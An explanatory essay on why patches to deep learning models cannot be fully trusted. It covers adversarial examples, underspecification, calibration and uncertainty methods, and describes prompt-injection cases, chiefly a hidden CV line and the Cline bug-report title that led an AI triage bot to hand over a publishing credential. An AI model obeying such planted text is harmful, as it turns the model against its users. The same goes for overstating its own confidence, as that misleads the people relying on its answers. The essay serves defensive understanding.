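# Why a security fix to a single deep learning model cannot be fully trusted, and how system design can compensate

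## How fixing a model differs from fixing software

A security fix, or patch, is a change meant to stop a known way of making a computer system misbehave. Ordinary software has been patched in the same way for decades. Someone reports a flaw, the developer corrects the code, and users install the correction. Deep learning models, now widely used for image recognition, speech recognition and text generation, also have security flaws, and their developers release fixes too. But a fix to a model changes something different from ordinary code, and there is less reason to assume it will hold.

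Suppose a photo-sharing site uses a model to block violent pictures, and someone reports that adding a barely visible pattern of noise gets such pictures past it. The supplier sends a new version and shows that it blocks the reported pictures. The site's operator now has to judge whether other noise patterns will still get pictures through, whether the new version makes mistakes that the old one did not, and what the rest of the site should do when the model gets a picture wrong.

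### What a deep model is and how it goes wrong

A deep learning model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The input, such as the pixel values of a picture or a text cut into short pieces (tokens), goes through many layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear step. Large models have billions of weights, which are set by a training program. It runs the model on examples, measures how far each output is from the wanted one (the loss), and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this until the model fits its examples. No programmer chooses the weights or writes down what makes a picture violent.

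Training examples come from a range of inputs, some common and others rare, called the training distribution. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the inputs in that range. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) draw on their examination of deployed systems with millions of users and cite an attack that used such inputs against an autonomous vehicle. Researchers projected images of stop signs, pedestrians and lane markers onto and around a road, and the vehicle stopped or veered out of its lane. The large image sets developers use for training do not label a projected sign differently from a real one, so a detector trained on them can be expected to accept both.

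An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that the model gets it wrong. The change is called a perturbation, and researchers usually cap its size. Given a model *f* and an input *x*, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ, no larger than some limit ε, for which *f*(*x* + δ) is the output the attacker wants. Such inputs exist because training only approximates the boundary that people have in mind, for instance between violent and harmless pictures. According to the Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter *Security and Privacy*, the attacker searches for places where the learned boundary differs from the intended one.

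Models that generate text have two further weaknesses. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a language model to break its developer's rules. In prompt injection, an outsider plants text in a web page, e-mail or document, and a model that processes it follows the planted text against its user's wishes. David C's 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it.

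How much this matters to an operator depends on the threat model, a description of what an attacker knows, can change and wants. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute directly which small changes to an input push the output towards the wrong answer. Evtimov and colleagues still consider this the most efficient way to make adversarial examples. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and look at outputs, and has to find such changes by trial and error, which generally takes many more queries. The photo site's attackers have black-box access as long as the weights stay secret, and they can alter every pixel of their own uploads, whereas someone trying to deceive a car's camera doesn't have that control over the pixels.

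### A corrected line and a shifted function

SQL injection is an old website flaw with a reliable fix. If a site pastes a visitor's text into a database command, the database may run that text as part of the command. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the text to the database separately, so the database can never treat the text as an instruction. A programmer can find the faulty line, change it, and know that every variant of the attack on that line will now fail, including those nobody has tried.

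No single weight in the photo site's model corresponds to that line. Engineers might repair the model by training it further on a noisy picture *x* that it used to let through. One training step changes the weights by −η∇L(*x*), where η is a small step size and ∇L(*x*) lists the slopes of the loss, one for each weight. The output on any other picture *x′* then changes by roughly −η∇*f*(*x′*)·∇L(*x*), where ∇*f*(*x′*) lists the slopes of the output. This change is zero only when the two lists are at right angles. Otherwise, the correction also alters the output on pictures the engineers never considered, often for the better, which is what makes training useful, but sometimes for the worse. A fix can even worsen the behaviour it targets. Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more prompt-injection attacks left agents, which are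 models that carry out tasks with software tools, easier to hijack.

Prompt injection also has no equivalent of parameterised queries, which fixed SQL injection by keeping instructions separate from data. David C points out that a language model takes in both as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. Developers can train the model to favour its instructions over anything in the data, or mark untrusted text as data. Both make an attack less likely to succeed, but neither enforces a separation. Filters that block known phrases are even less effective, because an attacker can keep rewording the attack. David C sees a good chance that nobody will ever find a fix for prompt injection as effective as parameterised queries are for SQL injection.

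The code around a model can also be a practical obstacle to fixing it. Evtimov and colleagues found systems in which later stages depended on a model's outputs following a particular distribution, so a new version of the model disrupted them. Systems that used stored outputs had to keep the old version running beside the new one until enough new data had accumulated. Engineers therefore could not issue quick patches, and exploitable flaws in the models often persisted for a long time.

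### An early statement and its main example

*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, deals with disclosure: whom to tell when somebody finds a flaw, and what to expect next. It lists four ways in which flaws in machine learning tend to differ from flaws in ordinary software.

Models are harder to patch than software, and the patches tend to fix a flaw only partly while they cost money or reduce accuracy. OpenAI, for example, noticed a bug affecting its language model GPT-3 but decided that it did not justify retraining, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million. Many systems are also inherently vulnerable, and stay in service with known flaws that the vendor cannot or will not repair. Lohn and Hoffman warned that securing a model against one attack can expose it to another. A defence that stops people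 hiding a tank from an image classifier, for instance, may make it easier to trick the classifier into detecting a tank where there is none. Flaws can also be specific to each user. A phone's face recognition adapts to its owner, so a deceptive input may work on one phone and fail on the next, and a security team cannot tell from a version number which phones are exposed. Lohn and Hoffman also wrote that demonstration attacks on models are of less practical use than attacks on software. A pattern painted on a missile launcher has to deceive the detector from every angle, and a single frame can reveal the launcher.

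Flaws in conventional computer systems can also be hard to fix. Spectre and Meltdown, for example, were hardware flaws whose fixes came slowly and made machines slower.

They gave one detailed example of a partial repair with serious drawbacks. They wrote that the winning entry in a contest to defend image classifiers fell from 79 to 62 percent accuracy, needed extra training on over a billion images, and still failed under attack more than half of the time. The example comes from *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018), and it needs some correction. Xie and colleagues used adversarial training, in which an attack program perturbs the training images afresh at every training step and the model learns to classify the perturbed versions. They also built filters into the network to suppress the noise that perturbations cause in its inner layers.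 The reported drop in accuracy, from 78.91 to 62.32 percent on untouched images, is for their comparison network, which had no filters. With filters, accuracy fell from 79.08 to 65.30 percent. Their training set, ImageNet, has about 1.28 million images, and 110 passes over it make about 140 million. The total exceeds a billion only if one counts each of the 30 intermediate steps the attack program took to make each perturbed image.

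"More than half of the time" also depends on the attacker. In the contest, the winning entry classified 50.6 percent of images correctly against 48 unknown attackers, with an image counted as a failure if any one of them succeeded on it. Against a 100-step white-box attack, it classified 40.4 percent correctly. These figures measure robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still gets right under the strongest attack tried within a stated limit, so the failures include images that the model would have got wrong without an attack. Xie and colleagues report that a filtered network similar to the winning one classified 65.30 percent of untouched images correctly, and 42.6 percent under a 2,000-step white-box attack that could shift each pixel by up to 16 of 256 brightness levels. The attack therefore made the network misclassify about 23 more images in every hundred, or about a third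 of those it would otherwise have classified correctly.

The repair helped a good deal. Under a shorter attack, the filtered network reached 55.7 percent accuracy, compared with 27.9 percent for the best earlier method. Lohn and Hoffman's general point still holds, since the defence lowered ordinary accuracy by about 14 points, took some thirty times the training computation, and still failed often. Xie and colleagues also give a harsher example. They scored the previous year's winning defence under the new rule against that year's five best attackers, and it classified 0.04 percent of images correctly. Two of the five attackers did most of the damage, and without them the figure was 13.4 percent.

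### What has changed since 2022

The brief's view that attacks on models have little practical use has aged worse than the rest of it, though it was reasonable at the time. Evtimov and colleagues had likewise judged that the small pixel changes in most academic work were no significant concern for deployed systems, because real attackers could seldom make such changes and had cruder methods that worked. *Security and Privacy* notes that nearly all the well-known attacks with stickers on road signs or specially made glasses came from academics demonstrating that they were possible. Spammers, however, have been evading spam filters by trial and error since the filters first appeared.

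An attacker can now target a language model by placing an instruction where the model will come across it, without needing gradients or favourable lighting. The term for this, "prompt injection", dates only from 2022, the year of the brief. Many models can now also act on what they process. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) describes how an attacker wrote an instruction into the title of a bug report for Cline, a programming tool. An AI bot that sorted incoming reports carried it out, and the attacker obtained the credential for publishing new versions of Cline. For eight hours, everyone who installed or updated Cline also received a separate AI agent with full access to their machine. The package was downloaded about 4,000 times before it was withdrawn.

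It is less clear how common such attacks are. For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google searched monthly archives of two to three billion web pages for known injection patterns. Much of what it found was pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI summaries, or requests that AI systems stay away. Malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but they were few and unsophisticated, and the archive leaves out most social media. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against agents. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the company had also used the technique, sending AI agents prompts that sought local data as part of its measures against abuse, and that it said in December it would stop.

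The security foundation OWASP ranks the risks in language-model applications. Coker (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that practitioners put prompt injection first in the 2026 edition, for the third year running, but that it would not make the top ten if the ranking were based only on recorded incidents. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend hard against injection, so few clean cases reach the public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers were simply not trying very often. The Cline incident shows only that an attack on a model can now do serious damage outside a laboratory.

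Suppliers have come to share the brief's low expectations of patches. Writing for Google's security team, Gavish (2026) said in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that one solves and moves on from.

### The claim that fixes to a single model are unreliable

Some researchers call these weaknesses "endogenous", meaning that they arise from deep learning itself and not from the computers or the setting in which a model runs. They argue that a security improvement to a single model is unreliable because deep learning is inherently uncertain, and they would rather build systems that combine several different models.

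Such improvements are "unreliable" in the sense that success against the attacks tried gives no assurance about attacks not yet tried, which is consistent with the collapse of the earlier contest winner. They can still help, since adversarial training greatly raised the share of attacked images that Xie and colleagues' networks got right. Evtimov and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis from deployed products. A model performs a statistical task, so a defender who sees an odd result cannot easily tell an attack from a new but genuine phenomenon, and the model's complexity makes it hard to control. They added that large software systems share these troubles to some extent, so the difference from ordinary software is one of degree.

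Those who hold the endogenous view give three reasons for it, of uneven quality. One is that models are too hard to interpret for engineers to locate a flaw and remove it, because nobody can follow how training turned examples into behaviour. This reason is imprecise as stated, since interpretability has no agreed scale. Its consequence for a fix is easier to measure, because an operator can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and count everything that changed besides the reported fault.

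They also hold that models cannot detect their own wrong outputs. This ability can be partly measured as calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Calibration varies in degree from model to model, so "cannot" is too strong. The argument also fails to separate factual error from bias and offensiveness. Its standard example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began producing abuse within a day of its release in 2016. Better confidence estimates would not have prevented this, because users had fed Tay the material it learned from. *Security and Privacy* classes the episode as poisoning, an attack on training data.

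The remaining reason is that models infer poorly about unfamiliar inputs. This can also be measured, as accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs, if someone can say which inputs count as unfamiliar. That can be difficult, since for many applications Evtimov and colleagues found no simple rule even for which inputs were valid. The proponents add a philosophical argument that models only extract patterns from known data and never produce new knowledge, so deep learning cannot predict new threats to itself. They offer no test of that premise, but the argument about security fixes doesn't depend on it, because a repaired photo filter may let through a new kind of noise whether or not models can make discoveries in other fields.

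## Measuring where the model's behaviour is unpredictable

The photo site's operator can better judge a repaired filter after finding out which pictures the current filter classifies little better than by guessing. Test accuracy, the share of held-back labelled examples that a model gets right, does not identify these pictures. It is an average over pictures like those in the training set, and attackers can upload different ones.

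### Ambiguous pictures and unfamiliar ones

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. Two moderators may disagree about a blurred photograph of a boxing match, for example, and collecting more photographs will not settle which of them is right. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about what the weights should be, and more data can reduce it. If the training set contained no pictures from thermal cameras, training did little to determine how the filter treats one.

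A single probability from the filter doesn't distinguish ambiguity in the picture from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the training data. Suppose an engineer trains ten filters separately and runs the same picture through all of them. If each gives a 50 percent probability of violence, the picture is probably ambiguous. If five give 99 percent and five give 1 percent, the average is still 50 percent, but the filters disagree because the training data didn't determine how to classify the picture. An ambiguous picture needs a moderator or a clearer rule, while an unfamiliar one needs more training pictures of its kind. Epistemic uncertainty matters more for security because an attacker can search for kinds of pictures that the training set left out.

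### Equal test scores, different models

A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-back data. The chosen model's score on that data then does not determine how it behaves on other data.

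The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic forecast. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. A β of 0.3 with a *D* of 10 days gives 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a *D* of 5 days. Both pairs fit the early data equally well but forecast different epidemics. In a simulation, two such fits predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

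The same thing happens with image classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet pictures, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated pictures. Any two copies disagreed on about 16 percent of the ordinary test pictures and on 51 percent of the pictures in ObjectNet, a collection that shows objects in more varied settings and positions.

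Some changes to the pictures had much less effect. For example, altering only the brightness gave a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Using a larger network that had first learned from 300 million other images reduced the problem but didn't remove it. This network was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on pixelated pictures and varied less there, but it varied more on pictures with altered contrast.

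A recent speech experiment isolates the effect of the seed more tightly. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (*Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, 2026) adapted one speech-recognition model six times on the same 460 hours of clear recordings, starting from identical weights each time. On held-back recordings from the same collection, the six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points. On a different collection, Common Voice, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that scored best on the original collection scored worst. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced but did not eliminate the seed's effect on how unevenly the model performed across groups of speakers. Training for three passes over the 460 hours instead of one did not reduce that effect.

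Language models also vary from run to run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that retraining a 35-billion-parameter model with a new seed shifted its scores more than any change to the data or training recipe did. The estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, but with only three runs the true value could be between 2.3 and 27.7. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that models trained from different seeds agree most on common words and least on rare ones. Only the larger models in that study became more similar again late in training.

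Retraining the photo filter to repair it produces another model from this range. Two repaired models can have the same ordinary test score but differ by several points on pixelated pictures. The operator should therefore ask for test results on unusual pictures for the exact version the supplier is offering, since results from an earlier training run may not apply to it.

### What a confidence score is worth

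Most classifiers also output a confidence, but a low confidence is not a reliable sign of an unfamiliar input. The network computes a score for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes and scores *s*₁ and *s*₂, the probability of class 1 is e^*s*₁ / (e^*s*₁ + e^*s*₂). Scores of (2, 0) give 7.39 / 8.39, or 88 percent. The formula depends only on the gap between the scores and does not measure how far the input lies from the training data.

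*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a very mild condition on the weights, a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100 percent as inputs move further out in almost every direction. A ReLU unit, which is common in neural networks, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units is piecewise linear: it divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function within each. A straight line leading outwards eventually enters a region that extends forever, and from there the scores change linearly with distance. If the scores are (2, 0) at one point, they can be (20, 0) at ten times the distance, which softmax converts to a confidence of 99.9999998 percent.

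Rescaling the scores does not fix this problem. In temperature scaling, the usual correction for overconfidence, an engineer divides all scores by a constant *T*, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-back examples. With *T* = 2, scores of (2, 0) give a lower confidence of 73 percent, but (20, 0) still gives 99.995 percent. For any fixed *T*, inputs further out still get confidence near 100 percent. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs fails for the same reason.

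Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are limited to the range from black to white and an image therefore cannot be infinitely far from the training data. For inputs that can be, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class stops a classifier from becoming arbitrarily confident far from its training data. But neither the limit on pixel values nor the extra class gives much reassurance about an attacker who changes each pixel of an ordinary photograph slightly.

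### Checking confidence against results

The operator can check the filter's calibration by comparing its confidence with how often it is right. Suppose the filter gives 95 percent confidence on each of 1,000 familiar pictures and gets 940 right. The gap is one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Then users start posting scenes from a new video game. The filter still gives 95 percent confidence on each of the next 1,000 pictures but gets only 700 right, a gap of 25 points. Errors have risen from 60 to 300, and a rule that sends every picture below 90 percent confidence to a moderator catches none of them.

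When confidence varies from picture to picture, engineers sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) · |accuracy in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|

Here *n_b* is the number of predictions in bin *b* and *N* is the total. The example has a single bin, with an error of 0.01 before the shift and 0.25 after it.

A well-calibrated model can still be useless. If 2 percent of the site's pictures are violent, a filter that gives every picture a 2 percent probability of violence is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell violent pictures from harmless ones. Researchers therefore also report measures such as the Brier score and the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The Brier score averages (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability of being right and *y* is 1 for a right answer and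 0 for a wrong one, so it penalises both poor calibration and uninformative forecasts. The AUROC measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that ranking answers by confidence separates right from wrong no better than chance.

Calibration error, Brier score and this use of the AUROC all need correct labels for the new pictures, but a small sample can be enough. If moderators label 200 recent uploads and the filter's true accuracy on such uploads is 70 percent, the accuracy estimated from the sample will typically be off by about 3 points, which is precise enough to detect a 25-point gap.

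### Ways of estimating uncertainty

A deep ensemble is a set of *k* networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. An engineer runs each input through all of them and averages their probabilities. Disagreement between the networks indicates epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble needs *k* times the storage of a single network and *k* times the compute for training and running, although *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) found that five networks gave most of the benefit of 50.

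The members of an ensemble may also agree on a wrong answer. A warning sign is that they hardly disagree even on inputs the engineer knows to be strange. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in BatchEnsemble, a method that needs fewer computing resources because its members share one set of weights and differ only in some learned scaling factors. On heavily corrupted images, disagreement between members, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, was 0.008 for BatchEnsemble and 0.176 for a true ensemble. BatchEnsemble was also hardly better calibrated than a single network. The networks tested were fairly small, and earlier work with larger ones had reported better results for BatchEnsemble.

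Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, and developers normally disable it when training ends. For Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, pass the same input through the network *k* times with different units switched off, and use the variation in the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Because all the passes use the same trained network, their outputs usually differ less than those of separately trained networks.

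The table shows the resources each method uses, as multiples of what a single network uses, and the calibration errors that Zamyatin and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes.

| Method | Networks to train and store | Passes per input | Calibration error, familiar images | Calibration error, heavily corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 0.034 | 0.323 |
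| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | *k* | 0.021 | 0.251 |
| Deep ensemble | *k* | *k* | 0.007 | 0.206 |

The ensemble did best in both columns, but its calibration error grew about thirtyfold. It was right on 57.5 percent of the corrupted images. If its miscalibration was all overconfidence, its average confidence on them was about 78 percent.

Conformal prediction works differently. It gives a set of possible answers with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. To get a 90 percent guarantee, the operator could proceed as follows:

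1. Collect 999 labelled pictures that the filter did not train on.
2. For each picture, compute 1 minus the probability that the filter gave to the correct label. A high number means that the filter did badly.
3. Sort the 999 numbers and take the 900th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new picture, keep every label whose number, computed in the same way, is no higher than the threshold.

If the filter's prediction is uncertain, the set may contain both "violent" and "harmless". The guarantee holds when the new picture comes from the same source as the 999, because its number is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order and so has at least a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 900. The method requires almost nothing beyond the labelling and works with any model, however poor.

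The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new pictures is equally likely. The video-game pictures violate this assumption. In the earlier example, the filter gave each picture 95 percent confidence and got 94 percent of the familiar ones right, so the threshold is 0.05 and the set contains only the filter's preferred label. That accuracy meets the guarantee, but after the shift the set contains the right label only 70 percent of the time, and it looks no different to the operator. An attacker breaks the assumption deliberately by studying the filter before choosing a picture. Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average across pictures and may fail badly for a rare kind.

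*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a related method for language models. The method's guarantee also lapses when the data change, but on languages other than those used to calibrate it, its calibration error was still only 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's own token probabilities. An operator can keep using such a method after a shift, but has to check it on newly labelled data because the proof no longer applies.

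### How the estimates hold up after a shift

Ovadia and colleagues made the first large comparison of these estimators on changed inputs. They tested image, text and advertising models, and distorted the images in 16 ways at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration worsened with every method as the shift grew, and good calibration on familiar data did not usually carry over to shifted data. For a quarter of the distortions of CIFAR-10, the calibration error was at least 0.288 for a plain network, 0.180 with temperature scaling, 0.174 with dropout and 0.110 for an ensemble. On the advertising data, temperature scaling gave worse Brier scores than no correction.

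In a harder test, classifiers trained on DNA from ten classes of bacteria were tested on a mix of DNA from those classes and 60 others. Even the best method was right on fewer than 65 percent of the sequences it classified with at least 90 percent confidence.

Deep ensembles performed best overall in 2019 and again in the 2026 test by Zamyatin and colleagues, but they do not always perform best. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compared the methods on networks that predict how a car's bumper beam deforms. An ensemble of ten networks made better predictions than Monte Carlo dropout, but its ranges contained the true value less than half as often as they should have. Monte Carlo dropout, with dropout rates set during training, gave ranges that fully covered the true values and needed a tenth of the training computation. The test involved one component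 with two adjustable dimensions, which may have limited how much the ensemble's members could differ.

Monte Carlo dropout can also fail. *Severe Domain Shift in Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (2026) describes a model that recognises actions from the positions of people's joints. On recordings from a gym, the model's accuracy fell below 1 percent, and dropout gave no useful warning about its answers with either 5 or 30 passes. More passes give a more precise estimate of how much this one network's output varies, but in this case the output varied little even when the answers were wrong.

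Whether uncertainty rises when a model fails also depends on the type of network. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tested object detectors on unusual depictions such as tattoos. The accuracy of one detector, Faster R-CNN, fell by about 76 percent, and its measured uncertainty nearly doubled, from 0.80 to 1.57. The accuracy of another, RT-DETRx, fell by about 69 percent, but its uncertainty barely rose. An alarm based on uncertainty could have worked with the first detector but would probably have missed the second's failure. Before relying on such an alarm, the operator should run the filter on pictures it is known to get wrong and check that the uncertainty rises.

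### Language models that state their own confidence

An operator can ask a language model for a confidence figure, which takes one query and no access to the weights. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 models of the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 generation, using 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25 percent confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, who scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than the guesser would. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, was among the newer models tested, so an upgrade does not guarantee better calibration.

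Calibration is worse on harder tasks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found no model well calibrated on proofs. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 came closest, with average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13. Almost all models had their largest calibration errors when they stated high confidence, which is when an operator would be least inclined to check their answers.

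Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a newer and stronger model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, on open problems in geometry. The model listed 100 conjectures that it rated itself at least 50 percent likely to settle. After the researchers removed unsuitable ones, 87 remained. The model had given these an average chance of success of 61.7 percent, but it settled 9, or 10.3 percent. Settling nine open conjectures is remarkable, but the forecast was far too high. Selection may explain some of the gap, because problems chosen for their high estimates will include many overestimates. The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. An operator could use such estimates to decide which answers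 to check first, but not as probabilities.

A model's stated confidence may also fail to reflect information inside the model about whether its answer is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the numbers inside several models as they ran. One direction in the space of these numbers indicated quite accurately whether the answer would be right. Another corresponded to the model's stated confidence and was almost at right angles to the first, so the two were nearly unrelated. When a prompt requested the answer and the confidence together, the two directions became opposed. People with access to the weights can read the internal signal directly, but customers who use the model through a supplier's interface usually cannot.

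Developers can also train models for calibration. *CALIBER* (2026) describes training a model to give one confidence estimate before it reasons and another afterwards. Training on mathematics also improved calibration on science and trivia questions, though errors remained. Such training can make confidence estimates more useful on unfamiliar tasks, but the operator still has to check their accuracy on the task at hand.

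### Rewording the question

A language model's answers can also change when only the wording of a question does. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered standard test questions without changing the correct answers. They took the most harmful change of each type and averaged the drop in score over six multiple-choice tests. Typing errors, stray spaces and similar changes to words lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5 by about 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, set to do minimal reasoning, by about 9.3. Paraphrases lowered the scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points. Another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have tidied up the questions, making them easier.

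Average accuracy can hide much of this instability. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four models that answer questions about images of diseased tissue. Paraphrasing the questions changed 8 to 23 percent of the answers but had no measurable effect on accuracy, because similar numbers of answers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable shift in the choices of four models when 262 prompts about whom or what to protect first were paraphrased, but it compared how often the models made a certain choice overall, so changes in opposite directions would cancel out.

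If a model refuses a harmful request in nine wordings out of ten, an attacker can still succeed by using the tenth. The operator should therefore measure the average score and also count the answers that change when a request is reworded.

### The attacker's problem

So far the changes to the inputs have been accidental or random. An attacker chooses them. With *L* for the loss and *y* for the correct label of the input *x*, the attacker tries to solve

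maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), subject to |δ*ᵢ*| ≤ ε for every *i*.

Here the limit ε applies to each input number separately.

A simple linear filter shows how much this choice matters. Suppose its input is a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each a number between 0 and 1. The filter multiplies each of the 10,000 numbers by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02, adds the results, and labels the picture "violent" if the total is positive. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.01, one percent of the range from black to white.

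To lower the total, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the total by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, and 10,000 of them lower it by 2. A picture that had a total of 1, or a 73 percent probability of violence, now has a total of −1, or 27 percent, and the filter lets it through.

Suppose a tester changes each pixel by the same amount but chooses the direction by tossing a coin. Most of the effects cancel. The typical change in the total is √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02, which moves the probability by less than half a percentage point. In a million trials, the largest fall in the total would probably be about 0.1. The chance that a random pattern lowers the total by 1 or more is less than one in 10^500. A supplier could truthfully report that a filter passed a million tests with random noise even though an attacker could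 defeat it with a single calculation.

The chosen change is √*n* times as strong as the typical random one, where *n* is the number of inputs. That is 100 times as strong in the example and nearly 400 times for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

In a deep network, the effective weights change with the input. An attacker with white-box access therefore computes the slope of the loss for each pixel, changes the pixels slightly in the harmful direction, and repeats from the new input, keeping the total change within the limit. This search can find a bad input but may miss the worst one, so a failed search does not prove the model is safe.

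Hein and colleagues saw the same difference between random and chosen inputs in training. A network they trained to have low confidence on random noise images still had high confidence on other images close to the noise. They then searched near each noise image for the image with the highest confidence, and trained the network on that one instead. This lowered confidence much more effectively, even when tested with a search five times as long, and accuracy on the original task stayed similar.

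A word cannot be changed by one percent. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, describes the search for harmful instructions as an optimisation over a discrete set of texts, and says that theories developed for images are hard to transfer because language models work with separate tokens and generate them one after another. An attacker still has an advantage over a random tester. Maloyan's program changed and paraphrased candidate texts, kept those that worked best, and repeated these steps. Without access to the weights, it succeeded in up to 73.8 percent of attempts against Gemma-3-4B, a small model used to judge other models' answers. Testing a handful of random paraphrases gives little idea of what such a search can find.

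### Why small changes can have large effects

Researchers have proposed several explanations for adversarial examples, and each implies something different about what a repair can achieve.

The simplest explanation is that the networks are nearly linear. ReLU networks are exactly linear within each region, so if the slopes do not change much over a short distance, many small changes add up as they do in the linear filter. This explains why attacks that follow the slopes work so well, but not why the slopes are so large or so widely spread. A filter with 100 weights of ±0.2, and all the others zero, would respond to random noise as much as the one above, but the attacker could change its total by only 0.2 instead of 2. Adversarial training also made the networks of Xie and colleagues much harder to fool, although they remained largely piecewise linear. Near-linearity therefore leaves open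 why ordinary training produces vulnerable weights.

One possible reason models rely on fragile features is that training rewards any pattern that helps predict the label, including faint textures that people overlook and that a small perturbation can erase or imitate. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied on a more visible pattern, the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training pictures but would not be there in use. This explanation fits the fact that robust training often lowers ordinary accuracy, since a model that gives up fragile features loses some useful information. It also suggests why an attack on one model often works on others trained on similar data.

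Useful features don't fully explain a model's weaknesses, because models trained on the same data can have different ones. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network and chose a small shift of the inputs that tripled the error of one trained model but barely affected another, which had the same test error and differed only in its random weights. In that case the weakness came from an arbitrary choice during training, which the data neither required nor ruled out. Engineers also can't use the useful-features explanation to predict which features are fragile.

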